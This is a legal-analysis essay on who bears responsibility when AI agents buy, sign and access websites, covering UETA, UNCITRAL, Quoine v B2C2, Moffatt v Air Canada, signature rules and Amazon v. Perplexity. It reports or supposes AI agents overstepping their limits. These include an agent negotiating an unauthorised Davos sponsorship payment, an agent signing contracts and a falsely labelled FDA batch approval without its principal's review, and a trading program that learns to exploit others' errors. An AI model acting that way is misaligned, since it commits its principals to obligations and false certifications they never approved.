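Proskauer reads UETA as making the user responsible by default, because the user most immediately directed the tool. The user chose to delegate the purchase, benefits from doing so, and can set a spending limit or insist on approving each order. The merchant usually knows nothing about the user's instructions. But a user cannot inspect or repair the model, and approving each order may not help much, because Proskauer expects people who are used to their AI tools to approve purchases without checking them carefully.

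The provider is better placed to make errors rarer, and it can spread their cost over many customers. The sale could stand even if the provider were held responsible, since the teacher could pay the retailer and then recover her loss from the provider. Baker McKenzie reports that a California statute enacted in 2025 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that the plaintiff was partly to blame. The teacher would still need a legal ground for her claim, because the statute only removes a defense.

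Providers' terms tend to shift the loss back to the user. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to indemnify the provider (cover claims against it). A court may refuse to enforce such terms if they were too well hidden or are unconscionable. Competition might also make the terms better for users. In 2023 the main providers of generative AI began to indemnify users against certain copyright claims, and Proskauer thinks similar promises could emerge for AI agents.

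The Future of Privacy Forum argues that UETA already prevents companies from making the consumer solely liable for a system's errors. That seems too broad. Section 10 governs errors between the parties to a transaction, here the teacher and the retailer. Its ban on contracting out therefore stops the retailer from taking away the teacher's rights under section 10(2). Her contract with the provider and the general law determine whether she can recover her loss from the provider. The ban would affect a provider directly only if it were also the seller.

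The argument for making the merchant bear the loss resembles the reasoning behind section 10(2), that whoever runs an automated checkout can build in safeguards. The retailer could ask the customer to confirm an order far larger than usual, and it loses little if the chairs come back unopened. But the retailer has done nothing wrong, and it would in effect be insuring its customers against faults in another company's software. Merchants facing that risk might refuse orders from AI agents.

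When an agent disregards a clear instruction, the most sensible arrangement is probably to hold the user to the sale and give the user a claim against the provider. The merchant then has an identifiable customer who owes the price, and the company that can fix the fault bears the cost. Under disclaimers like those Proskauer describes, users are bound by the sale but have no claim against the provider.

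### The United Nations model

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. The text, published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), applies to "automated systems", including those that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", so a court does not have to decide whether it covers programs that learn.

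Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is "attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this means the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited from what it did. The drafters had in mind systems that third parties run as a service, and made clear that the operator of the service is not necessarily the user.

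Under this test, the order for 100 chairs is very probably attributable to the teacher. Article 7 also prevents a court from denying attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, which answers one of the questions E-SIGN leaves open. Attribution does not by itself make her liable, because article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other law.

Article 8, which countries may omit, deals with unexpected actions by automated systems. If a party could not reasonably have expected an action attributed to it, and the other party knew or should have known that the first party did not expect it, the other party may not rely on that action. Unlike section 10(2) of UETA, article 8 covers errors by a party's own system and protects companies as well as individuals. It applies even if there was an opportunity to correct the error, but the parties can agree to exclude it.

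The teacher might satisfy the first condition, though the retailer could point to any warnings from the provider that the agent makes mistakes. According to the guide, such information is relevant, but users may not readily understand it. She would probably fail the second, because an order for 100 folding chairs is not suspicious. She would have a stronger case if her agent had ordered 10,000. The US law of mistake would give much the same results, so the main benefit of article 8 would be to state the rule plainly for automated systems.

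The second condition is harder to apply if the retailer's side is also a program and no human there knew about the order. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which it was put into operation, but left the problem to judges. Singapore's courts had already faced it in *Quoine v B2C2*.

### Courts and reform

Baker McKenzie wrote in 2026 that few US statutes or court decisions explicitly mention AI agents. The early test case it describes concerns access to a website, not whether an AI agent's purchase binds its user. Precedents on purchases like the teacher's may come slowly, since few people will take an $1,800 claim to an appeals court.

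Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman expect more litigation. According to the association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they ask in a 2026 paper what should happen when nobody can explain what an agent agreed to, on whose authority or under what terms. They conclude that existing contract and agency law is ill-equipped for autonomous agents, the trade publication Forkast reports. This seems too pessimistic for a simple purchase like that of the chairs, because existing law provides an answer, even if it rests partly on official comments and analogies. Their conclusion is more convincing for long chains of agents whose decisions nobody can reconstruct.

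There is little sign that a revision of UETA is coming. In February 2026 the National Conference, now called the Uniform Law Commission, announced two drafting committees and five study committees, none of which concerns electronic transactions, according to its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2026). The longer list in the Commission's *Study Committees* includes one on state governments' use of AI, but none on UETA or on contracts made by AI agents. UETA was also not among the acts that the Commission approved or debated at its July meeting, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026).

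Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reported that the European Commission was considering whether to build the UNCITRAL model into EU law or to rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, drafted such terms for the European Law Institute, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The institute had not approved the draft of 28 May 2026, which is for contracts between businesses and so would not help a consumer such as the teacher.

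## Whose knowledge and whose words: Quoine v B2C2 and Moffatt v Air Canada

Under the law of mistake, the outcome can depend on whether one side knew the other was mistaken. When two programs make the trade, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's highest court had to decide this without a statute on the point in Quoine v B2C2, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades. Four years later, in Moffatt v Air Canada, a Canadian small-claims tribunal considered the related question of whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer.

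### Thirteen trades in April 2017

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market maker, constantly placing buy and sell orders so that other users had someone to trade with. Its software set those orders using prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone.

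According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), B2C2's program calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. The program would have stopped if there were too few orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback, or "deep price", of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether. He settled on 10 after trying a much higher figure and then 50. He did this nine months before the trades, according to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021).

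On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making software, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. The software raised no alarm because its error notifications were off. Over the next six days the remaining orders dwindled. On 19 April the exchange's systems calculated from the thin order book that two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed. The exchange automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's fallback price.

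Thirteen trades went through at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04. B2C2 gave up 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received 3,092 bitcoin. Pulsar's account held only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had no check to stop it from selling about 3,000 on Pulsar's behalf. The next day Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's conditions that made a filled order "irreversible".

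Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which has two forms in Singapore. At common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set a contract aside if the other side merely ought to have known of the mistake, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Quoine therefore had to show what B2C2 knew or ought to have known, although nobody at B2C2 knew that the trades were taking place.

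### The programmer's knowledge

Four of the five judges held that the programmer's knowledge is what counts. In Singapore, as under UETA, two programs can form a contract that neither trader knows about, so Chief Justice Menon saw no point in asking what the traders were thinking at that moment. But B2C2's program was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so it could do only what Boonen had set it to do. A court can therefore trace the output to the person who chose it and ask why they chose it.

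In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. The majority extended the period to the moment the contract was formed, as the law firm WongPartnership also notes. Otherwise, a programmer who later discovered another trader's mistake could leave the program running and profit from the mistake. After the code is written, the knowledge of whoever is running the program also counts.

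The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected to the trial judge's approach, arguing that no programmer can know of a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority answered that the programmer need not foresee the particular mistake. It is enough that the programmer knows, or has reason to know, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and is acting to take advantage of that.

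Boonen did not meet this test. The trial judge had found that he chose the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in a freak market, and that he thought trades at that price unlikely. He had not considered borrowers like Pulsar. At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an e-mail with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority gave the e-mail little weight, because the contracts already existed and it suggested surprise more than a plan that had worked. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

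The majority had another reason for rejecting the common-law defence. In its view, Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, but they were not mistaken about any term of the trades, since the programs on both sides had worked as designed. A mistaken assumption of that kind does not make a contract void, even if the other side knows about it. Quoine would therefore have lost at common law even without the programmer's-knowledge rule, for which lawyers remember the case. The majority considered Boonen's knowledge anyway because it had left open whether equity can help with such a mistake.

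### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have thought, and concluded that such a trader would have thought something had gone badly wrong. Boonen's e-mail showed that Boonen himself had realised this.

Lord Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", objected mainly that the majority judged the offer months in advance and without regard to the market at the time of the trade. In an ordinary case of mistake, one side realises from the state of the market that the other has made a slip. Under the majority's test, a programmer who can imagine even one legitimate trade at an absurd price is safe, even if no such trade ever takes place.

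He relied on equity because it allows a court to protect innocent third parties. This mattered in practice because B2C2's software had used other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoin before the reversal. He accepted that Quoine had been careless, but did not think this justified a loss of perhaps millions of dollars. He pointed out that someone cutting a cable with a digger could have caused the same thing.

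The majority replied that the traders had agreed to be bound by whatever their programs did within the set limits. None of them had bargained for a last look before a trade became final, and the judges saw no reason to give them one afterwards. The two approaches give different results on the actual facts, and the difference narrows if the facts change:

| Facts | Majority | Lord Mance |
|---|---|---|
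| What actually happened | The trades stand | Quoine can reverse them |
| Boonen chooses the price to profit from other traders' errors | Reversal is possible, but only if equity covers mistakes about how the exchange works | Quoine can reverse them |
| Boonen discovers the fault on 18 April and leaves the program running to profit from it | The same | Quoine can reverse them |
| A real market upheaval takes the price to 10 bitcoin | The trades stand | The trades stand |

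Lord Mance seems to have the stronger argument on these facts. A trader who accepts the risk of automated trading does not obviously accept a price that everyone, including the other side, would recognise as the result of a malfunction. His test is easy to apply at 250 times the market price, but at one and a half times, reasonable traders would disagree about whether the price was an error or merely unfavourable, and the majority's concern for certainty would carry more weight.

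### A program that learns

The majority stated its rule for deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". Blycha and colleagues summarise *Quoine* more broadly, as holding that the relevant state of mind must belong to a natural or legal person and not to an algorithm. Other courts may well adopt that rule, but the Court of Appeal did not need to go that far.

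Suppose B2C2 replaces Boonen's program with one that learns by trial and error from years of market data. In training, absurdly priced offers occasionally make a large profit when another firm's system fails, so the program learns to place them. Nobody chose the prices, and nobody at B2C2 knows that the program makes such offers. Then Quoine's software fails again, and the same thirteen trades go through.

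Under the majority's test, the engineers did not know that only a mistaken trader would accept these offers, because they did not know about the offers, so the common-law defence fails. A court might say that they ought to have known, especially if such behaviour is a familiar result of that kind of training. But equity also requires unconscionable conduct, and in *Digilandmall* (2005) the Singapore Court of Appeal said that nobody can act unconscionably without knowing the facts that make their conduct unconscionable. If no human had the relevant knowledge, the doctrine of unilateral mistake does not apply and the trades stand.

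This would reward ignorance, because a firm whose programmer deliberately wrote a rule to exploit other people's errors could lose its profits, while a firm whose software learned to do the same without anyone noticing could keep them. Courts limit this problem partly by treating wilful blindness as actual knowledge. A manager who suspects what the program is doing and avoids looking at the records therefore gets no protection, but the doctrine doesn't cover a manager who suspects nothing.

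The "programmer" of an AI agent is also harder to identify when its developers and its user are different people. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or at least some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman over a major sponsorship payment that Heyneman had not authorised. If a contract had resulted and Heyneman had pleaded mistake, a court could have asked what the businessman knew. If the businessman had also used an AI agent, there might have been no person whose knowledge the court could examine, even if any person reading the messages would have seen that Heyneman could not have meant to spend the money.

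Lord Mance's test deals with this better because it depends on what a reasonable person would have concluded, whether or not anyone was awake at the time. He did not decide whether a court should help when the other side should have recognised the error but didn't, because B2C2 had recognised it at once. In US law, the *Restatement* rule on mistake can also release a party when enforcement would be unconscionable, whatever the other side knew. There is a strong case that enforcing a price 250 times too high would be unconscionable.

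If the trades stand, the mistaken trader bears the loss but may have a claim against whoever caused the mistake. Pulsar, for example, could try to sue Quoine, although Quoine's terms disclaimed responsibility for losses customers suffered by using the exchange.

### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

The claim in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was about careless words, so knowledge hardly mattered. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page where Air Canada said the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

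Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused, though one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument, though people often attribute it to the airline. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because a company is generally responsible for what its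 employees tell customers in the course of their work.

Rivers answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that it made no difference whether a customer got the information from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also did not accept that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against the linked page, since a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

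*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that the law does not recognize a chatbot as a speaker, so either its user or the company behind it must answer for its harmful words. In *Moffatt* the user was the victim, so only the airline was left to answer for what the chatbot said.

Moffatt won without having to show that anyone at Air Canada knew what the chatbot had told him. Negligent misrepresentation requires a failure to take reasonable care, and a company can be careless in running a system even if it never sees the individual answers. That makes the ruling easier than *Quoine* to apply to AI agents, but it gives little guidance on what reasonable care involves. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers did not say what testing or monitoring would have been enough.

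### How far the rulings carry

According to the law firm Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, the tribunal is an online body that handles certain claims of up to C$5,000. Its orders can be enforced like court orders, but no court has to follow its reasoning. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on written material. Two small errors in Rivers's arithmetic appear to have cost Moffatt C$20. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not submit them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

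The Supreme Court of British Columbia can review the tribunal's decisions, as *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025) illustrates. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports that Air Canada instead said it would comply.

Legal writers have given *Moffatt* more attention than a small-claims ruling usually receives. The barrister Jasper Wong writes in *Counsel* magazine that it "seems to be" the only authority directly on whether a chatbot's provider owes a duty of care for its statements. He notes that Rivers cited no authority for finding such a duty, but thinks English law would probably reach the same result. Young (2026) is more cautious in *When chatbots mislead*, because the traditional rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency.

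The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts with government backing, took a similar view to Rivers in a July 2026 statement on AI harms. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks a court is likely to treat a chatbot's words as a company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A clear warning that nobody reviews the answers makes this less likely. Deceit is harder to prove, because a human must have known that the statement was false or been reckless about it. That human need not have reviewed each answer, but must have been sufficiently involved in the chatbot's objectives, settings or deployment, so a claimant would face much of the same difficulty as in *Quoine*.

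The taskforce's statement is not binding either, though courts do consult its work. The majority in *Quoine* discussed the taskforce's 2019 statement on whether cryptocurrency is property. The new statement is unlikely to settle how mistake applies to contracts between programs, because the consultation draft excluded contract formation, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes.

*Quoine* is a stronger precedent than *Moffatt* because it binds Singapore's lower courts and came from a panel that included senior judges from Australia and Britain. Blycha and colleagues call it a leading common-law authority on responsibility for trading algorithms. Courts elsewhere are free to prefer Lord Mance's dissent, but English courts would find that difficult. His solution depends on a power in equity to set aside a contract for unilateral mistake, and the majority observed that English cases seem, on balance,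 to reject any such power.

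## Who can sign

In *Quoine*, the judges looked for a human state of mind behind trades that two programs had made. Signatures raise a similar problem, because a signature consists of a mark and an intention to sign. A program can make the mark, but the intention has to come from a person. The rules differ on who that person can be and whether they must have had the particular document in mind.

Suppose the head of a small US company that makes heart monitors gives an AI agent access to her e-mail, passwords and signing software, and tells it to clear her paperwork during a long flight. The agent puts her signature on a contract to buy batteries from a supplier in Ohio, a distribution agreement with a firm in Munich, and a quality record approving a batch of monitors for sale. It also signs a letter to the US patent office about an application she has filed in her own name. She sees none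 of the documents until she lands, and each signature comes under different rules.

### Four definitions

UETA defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process "executed or adopted by a person with the intent to sign the record". E-SIGN's definition is the same in substance. According to Proskauer, the agency in charge of New York's electronic signature law considers that law's definition to conform to E-SIGN's.

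The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014*, usually called eIDAS, distinguishes humans from organisations. It defines a "signatory" as "a natural person who creates an electronic signature". An organisation instead creates an electronic seal, data attached to a document to ensure its "origin and integrity".

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules, known as Part 11, for the records it requires. They appear in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997). The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has the most demanding rules. Its *Signature Requirements Related to Acceptance of Electronic Signatures for Patent Correspondence* (2024) allows commercial signing software such as DocuSign, but only if the named signer operates it.

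| Rules | Who can sign | What the signer must do |
|---|---|---|
| UETA and E-SIGN | "A person", which includes a company | Execute or adopt the mark, intending to sign the record |
| eIDAS | A natural person (an organisation can only seal) | Create the signature |
| FDA, Part 11 | "An individual" | Execute, adopt or authorise the mark as the equivalent of a handwritten signature |
| USPTO | The person named as the signer | Personally enter the signature |

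An AI agent cannot be the signer under any of these rules. They differ on whether it can apply somebody else's signature.

### Intending to sign a document you have never seen

The battery contract needs a signature because the Uniform Commercial Code generally makes a sale of goods for $500 or more unenforceable against a party that has signed nothing. The company, acting through its head, can meet UETA's definition if either of them intended to sign.

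According to UETA's drafters, intention is the critical element in a signature, so the same act may or may not count as one. Somebody may use a cryptographic key to sign a contract or only to log in. Some courts have treated the letterhead on a fax as a signature and others have not, because the senders' intentions differed. The company head's name at the foot of the battery contract therefore does not by itself prove that the contract was signed.

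She intended the agent to sign things for her, but she had no intention about this contract because she did not know its terms. The company could point out that UETA requires an intent to sign "*the* record", which suggests a particular document. However, in the drafters' example of the computer that orders stock automatically, the signature counts as the buyer's even though nobody looks at the order first. That result makes sense only if the buyer's intention when setting up the computer can cover documents it produces later.

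How far such an intention extends depends on the instruction. If she had told the agent to sign once the supplier accepted $20 per battery, her intention would clearly cover a contract at that price. "Clear my paperwork" is much vaguer, and she may have meant only routine forms. As with the teacher's chairs, a court would probably still hold the company to the contract, because the supplier could not know what she had told the agent. The supplier could also rely on the word "adopted" in UETA. If she reads the contract after landing and lets the deliveries begin, she has arguably adopted the signature, whatever she intended on the plane.

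No US court appears to have ruled on a signature applied by an AI agent. The closest cases concern humans who disputed what they had agreed to. In *Parrish*, an employee denied signing an arbitration agreement in his employer's online system. A federal court found that the employer's security procedures and records were enough to authenticate the signature, as Perkins Coie's *Arizona District Court Underscores Importance of Robust E-Signature Authentication* explains. Such records usually show whose login was used, but an AI agent using the company head's login would leave much the same records. The supplier could use them to help link the signature to her account, but not to show that she had read anything.

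Proskauer reports that in *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot* (February 2026), a federal court in Indiana held that a scam victim had agreed to the terms on a Bitcoin machine's screen before sending money. Under that ruling, a person's assent can count even when they badly misunderstand the wider situation. But the victim operated the machine, whereas the company head did nothing at the time of signing. To extend *Beckett* to her, a court would have to rely on her earlier decision to hand over the software.

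Under UETA and E-SIGN, then, the company probably bears the risk that the batteries turn out to be overpriced.

### Signatures and seals in Europe

Under eIDAS, either the company's head can sign the Munich agreement as a natural person, or the company can apply its seal as a legal person (an organisation). The agent can do neither in its own name, but it could operate the software for either.

The definition of a signatory does not specify how a natural person "creates" a signature, so someone who sets up a program to apply her name arguably creates the signatures it produces. This argument is harder to make for what eIDAS calls an advanced signature, which gives the other side better evidence of who signed. Article 26 requires that the signatory be able, with a high level of confidence, to use the signing data under their "sole control". That is difficult to show if an agent decides for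 itself when to use the signing data.

The corresponding rule for advanced seals, in Article 36, requires control but omits the word "sole". This suits organisations, where several employees or an automated system may need to apply the seal. A company that wants an AI agent to issue thousands of invoices can have the agent seal them. The seal is evidence that the invoices came from the company and that nobody has altered them since, but it does not imply that a human read each one.

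A seal does not necessarily show that the company agreed to a contract. Article 2(3) of the European Union regulation leaves the formation and validity of contracts, and requirements of form, to other law. Most commercial contracts need no particular form, so a German court could treat the sealed agreement as binding under ordinary contract law. But if national law requires a signature for that kind of contract, the distributor may have strong proof of where the document came from but no valid contract.

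### Signatures that only one human may use

Part 11 looks more permissive than UETA at first, because it covers symbols "executed, adopted, or *authorized*" by an individual, and UETA doesn't include "authorized." On its own, that word could cover a company head who tells her agent to approve a batch of monitors.

The rest of Part 11 makes that reading difficult. Each signature must belong to one individual, and nobody else may reuse it. The organisation must verify the individual's identity beforehand. A signature that does not use biometrics needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password, and only its "genuine owners" may use it. The organisation must also ensure that nobody else can use it unless at least two people collaborate. An AI agent that holds both the code and the password defeats this safeguard, because one dishonest employee with access to the agent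 could have it sign in the owner's name.

The agent chose to approve the batch while its owner was asleep, so it is hard to describe as a tool she used to sign. A lawyer for the company might still argue this, and the description would fit software that applies her signature when she presses a button. Part 11 requires people who sign many records in one sitting to use every signature component for the first record and at least one component that only they can use for each of the rest. The FDA thus made repeated signing quicker without allowing anyone to approve future records in advance.

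Each signed record must also state what the signature means, such as "review", "approval", "responsibility" or "authorship". If the batch record gives "review" as the meaning, that statement is false, because the company head reviewed nothing. The FDA accepts electronic signatures as equivalent to handwritten ones when they comply with Part 11, so the company may have monitors on sale without a valid approval. The company head is still responsible, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires companies to have written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions "initiated under their electronic signatures".

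The USPTO already barred secretaries from typing a patent lawyer's signature, even at the lawyer's request, before AI agents existed. Its guidance on AI tools (USPTO, 2024) applies the same principle to software. An AI tool may draft a document, fill in the forms and help to upload them, but it may not sign in its own name or enter a person's signature. The signer "cannot delegate this act to another person or entity". AI systems also cannot have USPTO accounts, and patent lawyers cannot register them as support staff.

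The guidance does not have the force of law, but the regulation it explains does. The USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* still listed the guidance as current in April 2026. Part of the guidance relies on the test for AI-assisted inventions that the office abandoned in November 2025, but that change did not affect the rules on signatures.

The letter the agent signed therefore does not comply. The office may not notice, since its staff can presume a signature is acceptable if the details around it are in order. If they have reasonable doubts, they can ask the company head to confirm or ratify the signature, or prove it is authentic. In serious cases the office can strike the letter from the file or end the proceedings. Unlike the battery supplier, the office loses little when a signature is invalid. The applicant bears the risk of losing her application.

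### Signatures that vouch for something

The USPTO requires a human signer because a signature on a patent document is also a certification. Whoever presents the document certifies that their statements of fact are true to their own knowledge and that they have made reasonable inquiries. Like the inventor's oath, the signature has value only if a human has done what it implies. According to the USPTO, the person must read and check the document, and relying on an AI tool's accuracy is not a reasonable inquiry. Someone who submits a list of earlier inventions must review every item on it.

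The best-known signatures of this kind come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Some executives had claimed not to know what was in their companies' accounts, and Section 302 makes that claim harder to sustain. In each annual and quarterly report, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and its financial statements are fair. They must also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have evaluated those controls.

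The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives these reports electronically, with the officers' names in type. Anyone could have typed them. Under Rule 302(b) of its Regulation S-T, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Signatures*, each officer must therefore sign a separate document that adopts the typed signature, no later than the time of filing. The company keeps this document for five years and must show it to the SEC on request. The officer may sign it electronically, but only after signing by hand a statement that the electronic signature is equivalent to a manual one. (The numbering is a coincidence: Rule 302 and section 302 are separate provisions.)

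Under this procedure, an AI agent could prepare the report and type the officers' names, much as an assistant might today, and the officers would then adopt their signatures themselves. Rule 302(b) does not contain the USPTO's word "personally", so an officer might argue that an agent could sign the separate document as well. The officer's main problem would remain, because the certification states that she has reviewed the report. The company head could agree in advance to buy batteries at $20, because a promise to buy can be general, but an officer cannot truthfully authorise a statement in January that she has reviewed a report that nobody will write until April.

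An officer who lets an agent certify every report without looking at any has therefore arranged for a false statement, and the SEC can bring a civil case over false certifications. A criminal case would be harder, because Section 906 of the same Act punishes officers who certify a report "knowing" that it does not meet the legal requirements, and an officer who never opened the report may not have known what was wrong with it. Prosecutors could argue wilful blindness, but this would be difficult if the officer sincerely believed the agent was checking everything.

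### Who loses when a signature is invalid

Applying the USPTO's rule to ordinary contracts would hurt the wrong party, even though the aim would be to ensure that a human has always seen the document. Suppose the agent signs for 10,000 batteries at $20 each, and the market price then falls to $12. Under the rule, the company could reveal that its head never entered the signature, refuse the batteries and save $80,000 by buying elsewhere. If the price had risen instead, the company would keep quiet and take delivery. The supplier would bear the risk in both cases, although it had a document with a proper name and an audit trail and no way to discover who had entered the signature. Other doctrines, such as apparent authority, might protect the supplier, but it would have to go to court to find out.

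A loose rule, by contrast, lets any "person" sign through any program. The supplier can then rely on its contract and knows which company owes the money, so it matters little if nobody read the document. Human review matters much more for the batch record. If the monitors fail, investigators will want to know who checked them, and the company could truthfully answer that nobody did and that the approval was still valid.

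The sensible choice depends on what the recipient of the document relies on. A supplier relies on a commitment, which a company can make through software. The FDA, the USPTO and investors rely on a human having looked at something. A strict rule is also more practical in those settings, because the USPTO can demand confirmation from the signer and the SEC can ask for the document in which an officer adopted a signature. A battery supplier could ask for similar proof before shipping, but for most orders the delay would outweigh the reduction in risk.

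If a legislature wants to require a human signer for private contracts, it could protect the other party by barring a company from using its own breach of that rule to escape a contract. A company that let an AI agent sign with its software would then have to honour the contract, and could still be penalised for breaking the rule.

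## Who accesses a website: Amazon v. Perplexity

An AI agent that can use somebody's passwords can log in to websites as that person, even if the website's owner has banned AI agents. This may be a crime in the United States, where the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had to decide who accesses the website, the customer who instructs the agent or the company that built it.

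### The offence

Amazon sued under § 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA. Somebody violates that provision by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or by exceeding their authorisation, and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer", which covers almost anything connected to the internet. The same test applies in criminal and civil cases. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that a civil claimant must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

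Congress had computer break-ins in mind. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the appeal, says in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that a House committee in 1984 considered the film *WarGames* realistic. In the film, a teenager gets into a military supercomputer and nearly starts a nuclear war.

Courts have since read the Act narrowly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Act, because he was allowed to use the database and his bad purpose did not matter. The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. It also said that to "access" a computer means to enter the system or part of it, such as a folder or database. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022),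 the Ninth Circuit added that public web pages have no gate, so entering them cannot count as access without authorisation.

### How Comet shops

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, which the court called the Assistant. According to EFF, the browser and the Assistant run on the user's computer, and Perplexity's AI models run on its own servers.

Suppose a user tells the Assistant to order printer ink from Amazon. The browser loads Amazon's page, and the Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. A model there chooses the next step and sends back an instruction, such as opening a product page. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the new page from Amazon. These steps repeat until the ink is in the basket. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes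 the court's conclusion that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions.

On this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. According to EFF, the user's password and cookie also stay on the user's computer. The cookie is the string of characters Amazon uses to recognise a customer who has already logged in. To Amazon, the order looks like any other order from that customer.

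Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that AI agents were not welcome in its store. Perplexity still chose not to send a user-agent string, a line of text that would have identified the Assistant and allowed Amazon to block it. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" identification and putting customers' data at risk. It sued a few days later. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that trespass is still unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity replied that Amazon was bullying a smaller company and wanted to protect its own advertising.

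### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until the case is decided. She found "strong evidence" for Amazon's claim and relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place. With its users' consent, it used their Facebook data to send advertisements for itself, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' consent did not authorise Power's access once Facebook had refused it. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun, whom the bank may turn away despite the friend's permission.

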